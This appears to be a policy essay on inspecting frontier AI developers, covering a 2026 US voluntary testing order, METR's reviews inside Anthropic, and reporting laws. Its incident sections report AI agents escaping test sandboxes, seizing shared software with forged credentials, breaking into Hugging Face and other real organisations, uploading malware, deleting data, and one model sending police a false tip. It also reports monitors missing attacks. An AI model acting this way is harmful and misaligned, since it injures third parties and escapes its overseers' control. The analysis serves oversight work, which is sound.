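On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". He had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026).

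Under the order, federal agencies must develop classified tests of models' advanced cyber capabilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, runs the tests, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). A participating developer can ask the government whether its model qualifies. If the model qualifies, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose, according to another law firm, Taft (*President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*).

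Thirty days would be a big improvement on less than a week, but it is a maximum, so the actual period could be shorter. A developer also can't train its model to pass secret tests as easily as public ones. But outsiders can't judge whether the secret tests are any good, and the benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities, so they wouldn't show whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon.

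The order states that it doesn't authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement. A developer can therefore decline to submit a model, or submit it and release it even if the results are alarming. An aircraft manufacturer can't deliver an aircraft that fails the FAA's certification tests.

Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) nevertheless advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days, and suggests that the order's framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. That is plausible, because an agency that already has the tests and staff could begin quickly if Congress made testing compulsory.

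The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework, according to Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026), who called the order "light-touch". In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed open questions, including how the review would work, which models it would cover and whether it would really be voluntary. On 3 August, the White House said the framework was final. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had not disclosed the document, the measures to be used or the starting date. It still hadn't published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

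It is also unclear which companies have joined. Outsiders can't check whether a developer is following a framework they haven't read, whereas California's SB 53 at least lets the public compare a company's reports with its published promises.

Companies have been more open about a separate agreement, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the White House at the end of September. They promised stronger internal controls and independent assessments, with a committee of each company's board to review progress. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that nobody announced any way to enforce them.

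### What METR read in private

Testing a model reveals little about the company's own conduct, so METR has tried to examine the companies as well.

METR's access has varied from one review to the next. For the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared internal documents, answered written questions and let METR interview staff. For the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the company shared an unredacted report, including five passages missing from the public version, and answered about two dozen questions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI then took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. They let METR test internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning.

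In a progress report that June, METR (2026) argued that regular assessments of a whole company are much more promising for this kind of risk than tests of a single model at its public release. The argument is strong, because a developer may use its most capable model internally for months before releasing it, or may never release it.

METR has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic's conclusions about risk while rejecting much of the argument for them. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. In May, METR (2026) replied that the survey had too few respondents, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the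 model, but would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. It expected Anthropic to revise the report.

In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to have severe, widespread misalignment that it hadn't detected. Misalignment means that a model acts on aims its developer didn't intend. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

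A conclusion that depends on the models being too weak will not last long if the models keep improving. The reviewers also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public report, and these made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

But Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, much like an official reading a company's confidential file. Anthropic could also have redacted or blocked their review. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company commented.

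Two researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. With deep access, they found gaps in it. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

METR's next project at Anthropic was to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In its August report, Anthropic had told the public that the work was going significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

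Anthropic's public statement was defensible, and a law against false statements probably wouldn't have covered it. But few readers would have taken "not yet" to mean "almost". METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from July's models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

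### Six evaluators in the office

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. He wanted other frontier companies to do the same, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started. The company is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and Accenture, a consulting firm.

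Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that METR's six-person team can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto. This is a clear improvement on the terms for the October review. Anthropic can still require the team to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

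METR's team resembles the NRC's resident inspectors at a nuclear plant, but the NRC supplies its inspectors' communications equipment, whereas Anthropic supplies METR's. A company can usually see what people do on its own computers, so Anthropic may be able to tell which files interest the evaluators.

Anthropic used its right to redact METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and state whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern, especially in a report about how quickly AI is speeding up. But without that evidence, readers have to trust METR's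 conclusions, much as they previously had to trust Anthropic's.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks this is a serious problem because nobody yet has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. AI evaluators have nothing like the plant drawings that a nuclear inspector can check a valve against, and a model that does well on a company's alignment tests may only have learned to do well on tests. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish the evidence so that other researchers can debate what it means. Her case is strongest for evidence about how a model behaves and weakest for details that would help a competitor build one, but Anthropic decides what counts as each.

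In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No". METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that conflict-of-interest rules for accountants would not allow such close ties. He also argues that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has.

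METR has called Anthropic's evidence inadequate more than once and told readers how much the company redacted, so its reviews don't read like the work of a captured evaluator. But the team has only just moved in, and the New York Fed's experience suggests that deference can develop quickly. Gyges is right about authority in any case, because Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. Goldman Sachs could not itself have dismissed Carmen Segarra, who lost her job at the New York Fed after criticising the bank.

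### What the company gains and keeps by consenting

Voluntary access has advantages. METR began working inside Anthropic about a month after Amodei's promise, without waiting for a new law or for an agency to hire staff. Engineers may speak more freely to a researcher whose work they respect than to an official who can fine their employer. Evaluators can also try out methods at a willing company before anyone writes them into a rule.

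Preparing for outside evaluators can also help a company find problems. In August, while gathering records of cyber tests for METR, Anthropic noticed a set that its own search had missed. The set included a fourth case in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company might eventually have found those records without the outside review.

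The disadvantages come from the company's right to refuse, delay or narrow the visit. When METR investigated the escape of OpenAI's agents that summer, it planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises. The data it received had limitations, and OpenAI invited it back twice to see more. OpenAI deserves credit for that, but it could have chosen not to. A developer under commercial pressure can also hand over a model a few days before launch, when even a worrying result is unlikely to change the date.

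Consent also affects which companies outsiders get to see. The four that joined METR's pilot may well be more careful than those that didn't. The EU, by contrast, can compel access to a model.

Every voluntary arrangement fails one of the six tests of inspection, the right of access without consent. The arrangements differ more on the other five. UK AISI and CAISI choose their own tests, but the developer decides what they can access. They usually come when a new model is ready, so they see the model but little of how the company works. METR's team is there continuously and can look around for itself, so it can observe the company's practices as well as read reports about them. On these points it comes closer to a resident inspector than any government official at an American AI developer does.

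Skilled staff are the greatest strength of the voluntary arrangements. The institutes and METR employ people who can test a frontier model, which most public authorities would struggle to do, but there are still very few such people. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has warned that access isn't enough without expertise and tests that others can repeat.

None of these institutes or evaluators can order a developer to fix a flaw or to stop. OpenAI repaired the flaws in ChatGPT Agent in a day because it agreed that they were flaws and the repair took little effort. An evaluator would have a harder time persuading a developer to delay its most valuable model for three months on evidence that the developer disputed and had the right to redact.

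## How did the AI agent incidents of 2026 come to light?

The companies involved, not an inspector, discovered the three best-known AI agent incidents of 2026. Hugging Face noticed that an AI agent had broken into its systems, and OpenAI later realised that its own models were responsible. Anthropic found the other two incidents. None of the victims it reached had known that an AI model was involved.

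| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic and three organisations | Anthropic and Philadelphia police |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Break-in, 11–13 July | Break-ins, the earliest in April | False tip, 18 July |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face, which announced it on 16 July | Anthropic, 23–24 July | Anthropic, 28 September |
| When the company told the victim | 20 July | 27 July | 7 or 8 October |
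| When the company told the public | 21 July | 30 July | 9 October |

### The warnings at OpenAI

In July, OpenAI was testing how well two models could hack, GPT-5.6 Sol and a highly capable research model that it did not intend to release. The agents were supposed to stay in a closed test environment, but they reached the internet, looked for material that would help them with the test, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

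When Hugging Face announced the attack, it knew that an AI agent was responsible but not which model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own network. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

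That was quick, but OpenAI had missed several chances to act sooner. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using shared software to exchange messages with other agents, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents in a hacking test. The on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it.
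- On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the shared software, staff discovered that somebody had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and resumed hacking tests on 7 July.

The agents were back on the internet on 8 July, using a different flaw. In May, another team had seen some of the messages the agents sent each other, but the incident managers hadn't grasped the messages' significance. The NRC had a similar problem at Davis-Besse, where it failed to connect what its own staff knew.

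OpenAI stopped training and running the research model on 25 July, but four days later it had to shut down another version from the same family. It has promised stronger isolation, more monitoring of its models' reasoning and a central process for handling incidents. According to Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company's investigation also found that training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour.

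### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. On 23 July it began searching the records of 141,006 test runs, and it stopped all its cyber tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It managed to reach two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

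The models were doing "capture the flag" exercises built by Irregular, an outside testing company. Their instructions stated that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In one exercise, Claude attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In another, it uploaded malicious software to a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it before the library removed it about an hour later. In the third, a research model broke into a company's application but stopped after identifying the target as real.

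In late July, Stan described the Hugging Face attack as the first documented case of an AI agent escaping a test and attacking another company's live systems. Nobody had yet noticed that Claude models had attacked real companies months earlier.

Anthropic later corrected its first account in several ways. In August, while gathering records for METR, it found a fourth case, which dated from January. Anthropic had written in July that one model gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In September, it added that this model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. It also withdrew its suggestion that the incidents were mainly operational failures, and it regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written.

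Publishing an early account and correcting it later was better than waiting six weeks to say anything. But outsiders couldn't have found these errors, because Anthropic held the records. The office of U.S. Rep. Casar complained in a letter that Anthropic had not fully answered whether the three incidents were the only ones. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious as the four. It also signed an agreement that gives METR eight weeks to investigate, with a possible extension, and lets employees share confidential information.

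Anthropic has since built a monitor that blocks an agent when it tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets internet access. The company asks outside testers to keep cyber tests off the internet by default and to check the connection before each test. It admitted that it had generally reviewed only a sample of test records, and only after the tests.

### The tip to the Philadelphia police

On the night of 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing tasks on randomly chosen web pages as part of an automated test. One page described an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the police. Claude submitted a tip saying it might have seen somebody "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited actions such as creating accounts and making purchases, but not submitting forms.

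The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic didn't discover the tip until 28 September. The police say Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Anthropic gives the date as 8 October and says it shared the finding as soon as it finished its technical review.

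The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip, then another nine or ten days to tell the police. A stricter reporting deadline could have shortened only the second period, because Anthropic couldn't report the tip before noticing it.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes the tip among several incidents that it says had minimal real-world impact. Some of the others also involved government websites. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified the agencies involved but didn't name them publicly, partly at their request. The Philadelphia police identified themselves as one of the agencies. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

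### Did the law require a report?

The false tip was not a critical safety incident under California's SB 53, because it injured nobody and didn't involve deceiving Anthropic. Claude Haiku 4.5 is also one of Anthropic's smaller models, so it may not meet the law's computing threshold.

Anthropic's four break-ins probably didn't have to be reported under SB 53 either. The law covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but Anthropic found no attempt to evade its oversight or hide evidence. Anthropic published the first three cases six days after finding them, and if the law had applied, it would have had 15 days to tell the state.

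California's Office of Emergency Services has said that the Hugging Face break-in also fell below the threshold. An earlier event at OpenAI might have come closer, because the agents that took control of the shared software in June used forged credentials, which looks like deception aimed at the developer's controls. The law would still have required a report only if OpenAI concluded that this showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Even then, the report might not have come in time to help, because OpenAI discovered the takeover on 5 July and would have had until 20 July to report it, a week after the Hugging Face break-in ended.

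A 72-hour deadline, like the one in New York's RAISE Act, would have fallen on 8 July, the day the agents got back onto the internet. An official would have had to understand the report and act within about three days to prevent the break-in.

Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act's definition covers incidents that lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It also covers breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, which could include data protection law. The case in which Claude downloaded user data and deleted records may therefore be the most likely to qualify, if the data concerned people in the EU. Anthropic hasn't named the company, so outsiders can't tell whether it did.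 The false tip almost certainly doesn't meet the definition.

The EU's code of practice asks its signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. If the break-ins count as serious breaches, OpenAI's report was due by 25 July and Anthropic's by 29 July. The AI Office could not enforce either deadline at the time, because its powers began on 2 August.

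Constantin reports that lawyers also disagree about whether the Act's exemption for research and testing covers these incidents. The case for exemption is stronger for Anthropic, whose incidents all happened in tests of a kind it runs before releasing models. It is weaker for OpenAI because GPT-5.6, a commercial product, took part in the attack, although the research model did most of it. The European Commission appears to take a broader view of the Act's reach. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that when asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Act was "fully enforced".

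The Commission has confirmed that OpenAI filed an incident report about another case, in which its agents left each other messages on an Austrian wiki. That seems less serious than breaking into a company, so OpenAI may not be interpreting its reporting duty as narrowly as possible. But Regnier wouldn't say when the report arrived, so the public can't judge whether OpenAI filed it without undue delay.

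### What voluntary disclosure achieved

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July did more good than any of the reporting laws. Anthropic began its search two days later, and as a result at least two organisations learned that an AI model had broken into their systems. OpenAI also published embarrassing details, including the decision to let a test continue after the June alert. A company that expected a fine for every admission might have disclosed much less.

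But companies don't always disclose incidents themselves. Google's Gemini model guessed its way into the websites of three real companies during a test in May. Google didn't disclose this until the Wall Street Journal approached it, according to a report in The Verge that Bot Mutiny summarises. Cornelißen notes that outside researchers reported in September that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a public software library, in May.

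Conrad Stosz, a former head of CAISI who now works at the AI oversight lab Transluce, found it encouraging that Anthropic had disclosed more incidents voluntarily. He said this also underlined the need for credible, independent verification.

### What an inspector might have found earlier

A resident inspector would have been most useful at OpenAI. With access to the security alerts and the teams involved, she would have had two clear chances to ask questions before the agents reached Hugging Face. On 27 June, she could have asked why staff were letting the test continue. On 5 July, she could have asked what else the agents had been doing with the shared software, and perhaps connected the takeover with what another team had seen in May.

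An inspector might also have accepted the staff's explanation. OpenAI's own responders had the alerts and still underestimated the danger, just as the resident inspector at Davis-Besse underestimated the danger there. She would have needed training in how AI agents behave, and the power to keep the tests stopped on 7 July while she got answers.

At Anthropic, an inspector couldn't have learned about the internet connection by talking to people, because neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about it. She could have found it by trying to open a website from inside the test environment. Irregular, a supplier, had built the environment, so she would have needed access to its systems as well as Anthropic's. FAA inspectors already have the right to inspect both aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers.

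An announced visit would have worked as well as a surprise one, provided the inspector tested the right environment, because nobody was hiding the connection. Spot checks of the records would probably have failed. The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, so an inspector who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. A targeted search with AI tools took Anthropic about a day, and an official with access to the records could have demanded such a search in the spring.

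A review before release would have been the least useful check. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so the review would not have covered it. Anthropic did examine its models before release, but this gave no warning of behaviour this serious. Nobody had thought to test a model in an exercise that looked partly real and had no permitted solution. Government testers might have thought of it, but UK AISI's test of Mythos 5 also ended with the model acting against real organisations.

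Some of what happened would probably have escaped any inspector. OpenAI's agents, for example, used flaws in the shared software that nobody had known about. Even an inspector who read a model's reasoning could have drawn the wrong conclusion. When Anthropic tried one of its new monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 incident, the system missed the attack because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

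The false tip was submitted through a single form on a randomly chosen website. An inspector reviewing the test's instructions might have asked why they didn't forbid submitting forms, but she would have been lucky to think of it. Software that checks every action as it happens would have had a much better chance of catching the tip, and an inspector could have found out whether Anthropic was running any.

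## Why has frontier AI no inspectorate, and do the reasons hold?

In 2023, the head of OpenAI asked Congress to create an agency that could license AI developers. American lawmakers have since considered licences, compulsory audits and a state board for frontier models, but have mostly required companies to publish documents instead. Their reasons are serious, but most are objections to letting officials decide which models are safe enough to release. They are much weaker objections to sending inspectors to check whether a company does what it says.

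### From licences to published frameworks

At a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, a senator asked the witnesses which rules they would write (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-037*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted a new agency to license any AI effort above a certain level of capability, specific tests that a model must pass before release, and independent audits. One test would check whether a model could copy itself and escape. Altman said the licences were for much more powerful future systems, not the models of 2023. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, wanted a safety review like the FDA's and an agency that could recall products already in use.

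Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) described how such a system might work. Its 24 authors, who included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, wanted governments to set safety standards, make developers register and report on their work, and enforce the standards. A supervisory authority could punish violations, or the government could license the release of frontier models and perhaps their development. The authors warned against both overregulation and moving too slowly.

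President Biden's executive order that autumn only introduced reporting requirements for the largest models. According to an essay in Lawfare, an apartment building still got more public oversight than a frontier model. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

California nearly went further with the Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which would have applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train. From 2026, their developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year and give the Attorney General the full audit report on request. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. The theft of a model's weights could have counted as a reportable incident even if nobody was hurt, which isn't true under SB 53. A new Board of Frontier Models would have approved changes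 to the list of models covered. But the bill didn't provide for state inspectors.

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest models and could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based more firmly on evidence. He didn't mention the audits, and he agreed that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

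Lawmakers also added an audit requirement to SB 53, which California passed into law the next year, but later removed it to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Anthropic supported the bill, while OpenAI complained about regulation "stifling innovation". Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* found that complaint even weaker once the audits had been removed. Lawmakers seem to have dropped the audits to get the bill passed, although nobody had shown that audits wouldn't work.

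By then Altman had changed his emphasis. Fortune (2025) reported that in May 2025 he told senators ill-considered regulation mustn't slow down American AI. The Trump administration made a similar argument. When the president signed his June 2026 order on voluntary testing, the White House said it was not overseeing AI models, because such "government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation. Daily, Halse and colleagues (2026) note in *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* that an earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days for testing instead of 30. The president withdrew that draft after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, urged him to reconsider. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have proposed making the testing compulsory.

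The companies may be changing their minds again. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a plan for federal oversight in June 2026, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). In July, Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis called for a US-led standards body, as *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) reports.

### No agreed standards

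An inspector needs rules to check a company's practice against, and AI has few settled ones. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes both the standards and the science of the risks as being at an early stage, and notes a debate about whether to create a frontier AI regulator soon or later.

The comparison with older industries is weakest on measuring risk. Engineers know roughly how often pumps and valves fail, so the NRC can estimate how much a fault raises the chance of damage to a reactor's core. AI has no agreed measure like this, as *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out. Drug inspectors can test a few tablets and learn a lot about the rest of the batch, because the tablets should all be the same. A model's answers to a thousand questions are a much poorer guide to what it will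 do in a situation nobody has tested.

Aviation regulators examine software. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes DO-178C, a standard that requires manufacturers to document their software throughout its life so that authorities can trace how it was built. An auditor can follow a safety requirement to the code that meets it. But a frontier AI model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training, so there is no particular line of code an auditor could check to confirm that the model won't attack a real company.

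An AI inspector therefore couldn't certify that a model is safe in the way the FAA certifies an aircraft. She could still check many facts, for example by trying to open a website from inside a hacking test that the company says has no internet access. SB 1047 would have required developers to write their safety protocols clearly enough for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether they had followed them. Checking companies against their own protocols is a sensible way to inspect before there are common standards. But a company can promise very little, which is why SB 1047 also required reasonable care.

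Bank supervisors have worked without a precise standard for generations. Tarullo (2026), a former Federal Reserve governor, notes that Congress has never specified how safe supervisors should try to make banks. As a result, he writes, people can blame almost any bank failure at least partly on poor supervision. An AI inspectorate would have the same problem after its first disaster.

### Technology that changes faster than rules

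Newsom argued in his veto message that any framework must keep pace with the technology. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) gives an example of how a law can fall behind. Many rules identify dangerous models by the scale of their initial training, but developers had started to improve models by letting them reason for longer before answering. The essay prematurely treated progress from larger training runs as ending, but its warning still applies, because a threshold based on one method can miss a model that gained its abilities by another.

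Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would avoid this by regulating large developers instead of particular models or uses. A law that covers OpenAI as a company, or a right to see its records, still applies when OpenAI changes how it trains its models.

Rapid change is also a reason to inspect more often. The LessWrong essay argues that the right frequency depends on how quickly safety can deteriorate. Regulators can examine an airliner's design closely and then check production less intensively because the design stays much the same, but AI developers keep training and modifying models between releases. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July 2026, and its agents were back on the internet the next day. A yearly audit, even with an up-to-date checklist, would not have helped.

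### Harms that may never happen

Libertarian writers such as Adam Thierer go further and argue for "permissionless innovation", in which governments enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards but otherwise leave developers alone. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI policy, explains this view's appeal by comparing AI with nuclear energy. Heavy regulation arguably deprived the world of much cheap, clean nuclear power, and rules against speculative AI risks could do similar damage.

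This is a strong argument against making companies prove that their models could never cause a catastrophe. The probability of such a catastrophe is much harder to estimate than the risk from a reactor. Even Kierans and colleagues, who think AI should learn from nuclear power, acknowledge that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem unclear by comparison.

But uncertainty is a poor reason not to inspect. Newsom wanted evidence before he would accept strict rules, and much of the best evidence is inside the companies. In early 2026, Anthropic's internal tests showed that Claude Mythos Preview could find hidden flaws in software faster and on a larger scale than any existing tool or human effort, and the company decided not to release the model to the public. On 7 April, the Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve privately briefed the heads of five major banks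 about it, according to Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*. The evidence of this risk to the financial system came from a company's own tests, and a more secretive developer might not have disclosed it.

An inspectorate also doesn't need to copy the rest of nuclear regulation. Officials could examine a developer's model testing without requiring a permit for each model. If they found little to worry about, that would be a good reason to leave the rules light.

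### Officials who know less than the company

At the 2023 hearing, Senator John Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to run the new agency, and Altman replied, "I love my current job." Any government that wants to inspect AI has to recruit people who could earn far more at AI companies.

A shortage of experts can weaken even a compulsory test. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so the requirement would depend on CAISI having enough staff to finish on time.

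Wills gives the fullest reply. He points out that governments already supervise nuclear power, aviation, medicines and pollution, although the companies know more than the officials in each case. The officials don't have to run the plant or design the aircraft. Conti-Brown and Vanatta, in *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision*, describe a similar division of labour in banking, where the bank manages its everyday risks and the government keeps control over the risk that remains.

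A supervisor can therefore start by examining how a company makes decisions. Federal Reserve staff ask bankers questions such as "How did you get comfortable with that decision?", according to the LessWrong essay. They examine the data more closely when a question is especially important or they suspect the bank has misled them. An official who couldn't design a test for deception in a model might still notice that a company lowered the pass mark after its model failed, or ask why a rival uses a stricter test.

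Wills would give supervisors access to information and discretion over how to respond to it. They could read documents and interview staff, as bank supervisors do. They could also observe meetings and ask for more information whenever something worried them, without having to open a formal investigation. They could then give informal advice or require changes to a company's practices. In his full paper, Wills suggests that they should be able to "prohibit, delay, order modifications to, or undo" the deployment of a model. In extreme cases they could revoke a licence.

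He doesn't expect supervisors to use all of this at once. At first, they would mainly collect regular reports, learn how each company works and pass on good safety practices from one to another. They could also find out about unannounced models that a company uses internally, and slow the release of a powerful model to give critical institutions time to prepare.

Wills's argument shows that a regulator doesn't have to match a company's expertise, but not that it can manage with very little expertise of its own. The resident inspectors at Davis-Besse had excellent access but no training in the corrosion they missed. Wills accepts that agencies need technical staff and must compete for them, and he hopes that public service and real decision-making power will make up for some of the difference in pay. The UK AISI has recruited such people, but it doesn't need enough of them to watch every developer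 continuously.

### Discretion without much accountability

An official who can delay a product worth billions, on her own judgement and mostly in private, has a lot of power. Wills takes this seriously. In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, his full paper, he would allow supervision only under three conditions:

- no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal
- the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion
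- supervision could actually achieve it.

He thinks frontier AI meets all three, because fixed rules would either block useful work or miss the real dangers.

He also borrows safeguards from banking and other industries. Supervisors would move to a different company at least every five years and wait several years before taking a job with one they had overseen. They would do more of their work away from the company's offices and examine the same issue at several companies at once, which makes unusually lenient treatment easier to spot. Other organisations would review their work, or several agencies would share the work. Each team might also include someone assigned to argue against its conclusions.

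Most of these safeguards would help with officials who become too friendly with the companies they supervise, a problem Carmen Segarra's recordings illustrated at the New York Fed. They would do less about officials who are unfair or overcautious. Outside review would help, but companies share sensitive information partly because supervisors promise to keep it confidential, so the public would see little of what happened. Without a safety standard in law that states what supervisors should achieve, it is also hard for anyone to show that they used their discretion badly. Wills's case for giving officials access is stronger than his case for letting them stop a launch, and a legislature could grant the first power more freely than the second.

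### Weights and trade secrets

The security risk that Wills acknowledges matters so much because a model, unlike a reactor, can be stolen in full by copying its weights.

The LessWrong essay suggests that, for the most sensitive work, officials who need full access to a model should examine it at the company's offices, without taking away a copy of the weights. They would probably have little interest in the training algorithms, which are among the most valuable trade secrets. They would want the evidence that the company's safety team relies on, such as test results, the model's written reasoning and anonymised records of what it does.

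A few officials working on the company's own machines would add only a little to the risk of theft, since its engineers use the same systems every day. They might even reduce it by checking whether the company protects its weights as well as it claims. But the company could watch what they look at, as Anthropic may already be able to do with METR's team. To prevent this, the EU lets officials have the logging switched off, but that makes theft harder to detect, and no arrangement completely avoids both problems.

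### Licences, incumbents and innovation

Business groups object mainly to the cost. The California Chamber of Commerce welcomed the veto of SB 1047 and said the bill would have stifled innovation (CalChamber, 2024). Licensing can also protect established companies, because a large developer can pay for lawyers and wait out months of delay more easily than a new rival can. Some people were therefore suspicious when Altman, who ran the leading AI company, called for licensing.

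Licensing can also spread beyond the companies that develop the models. The campaign group ControlAI has proposed licences for companies that build applications on somebody else's licensed model, with automatic approval if the application doesn't make the model significantly more capable. Many small firms would still have to apply.

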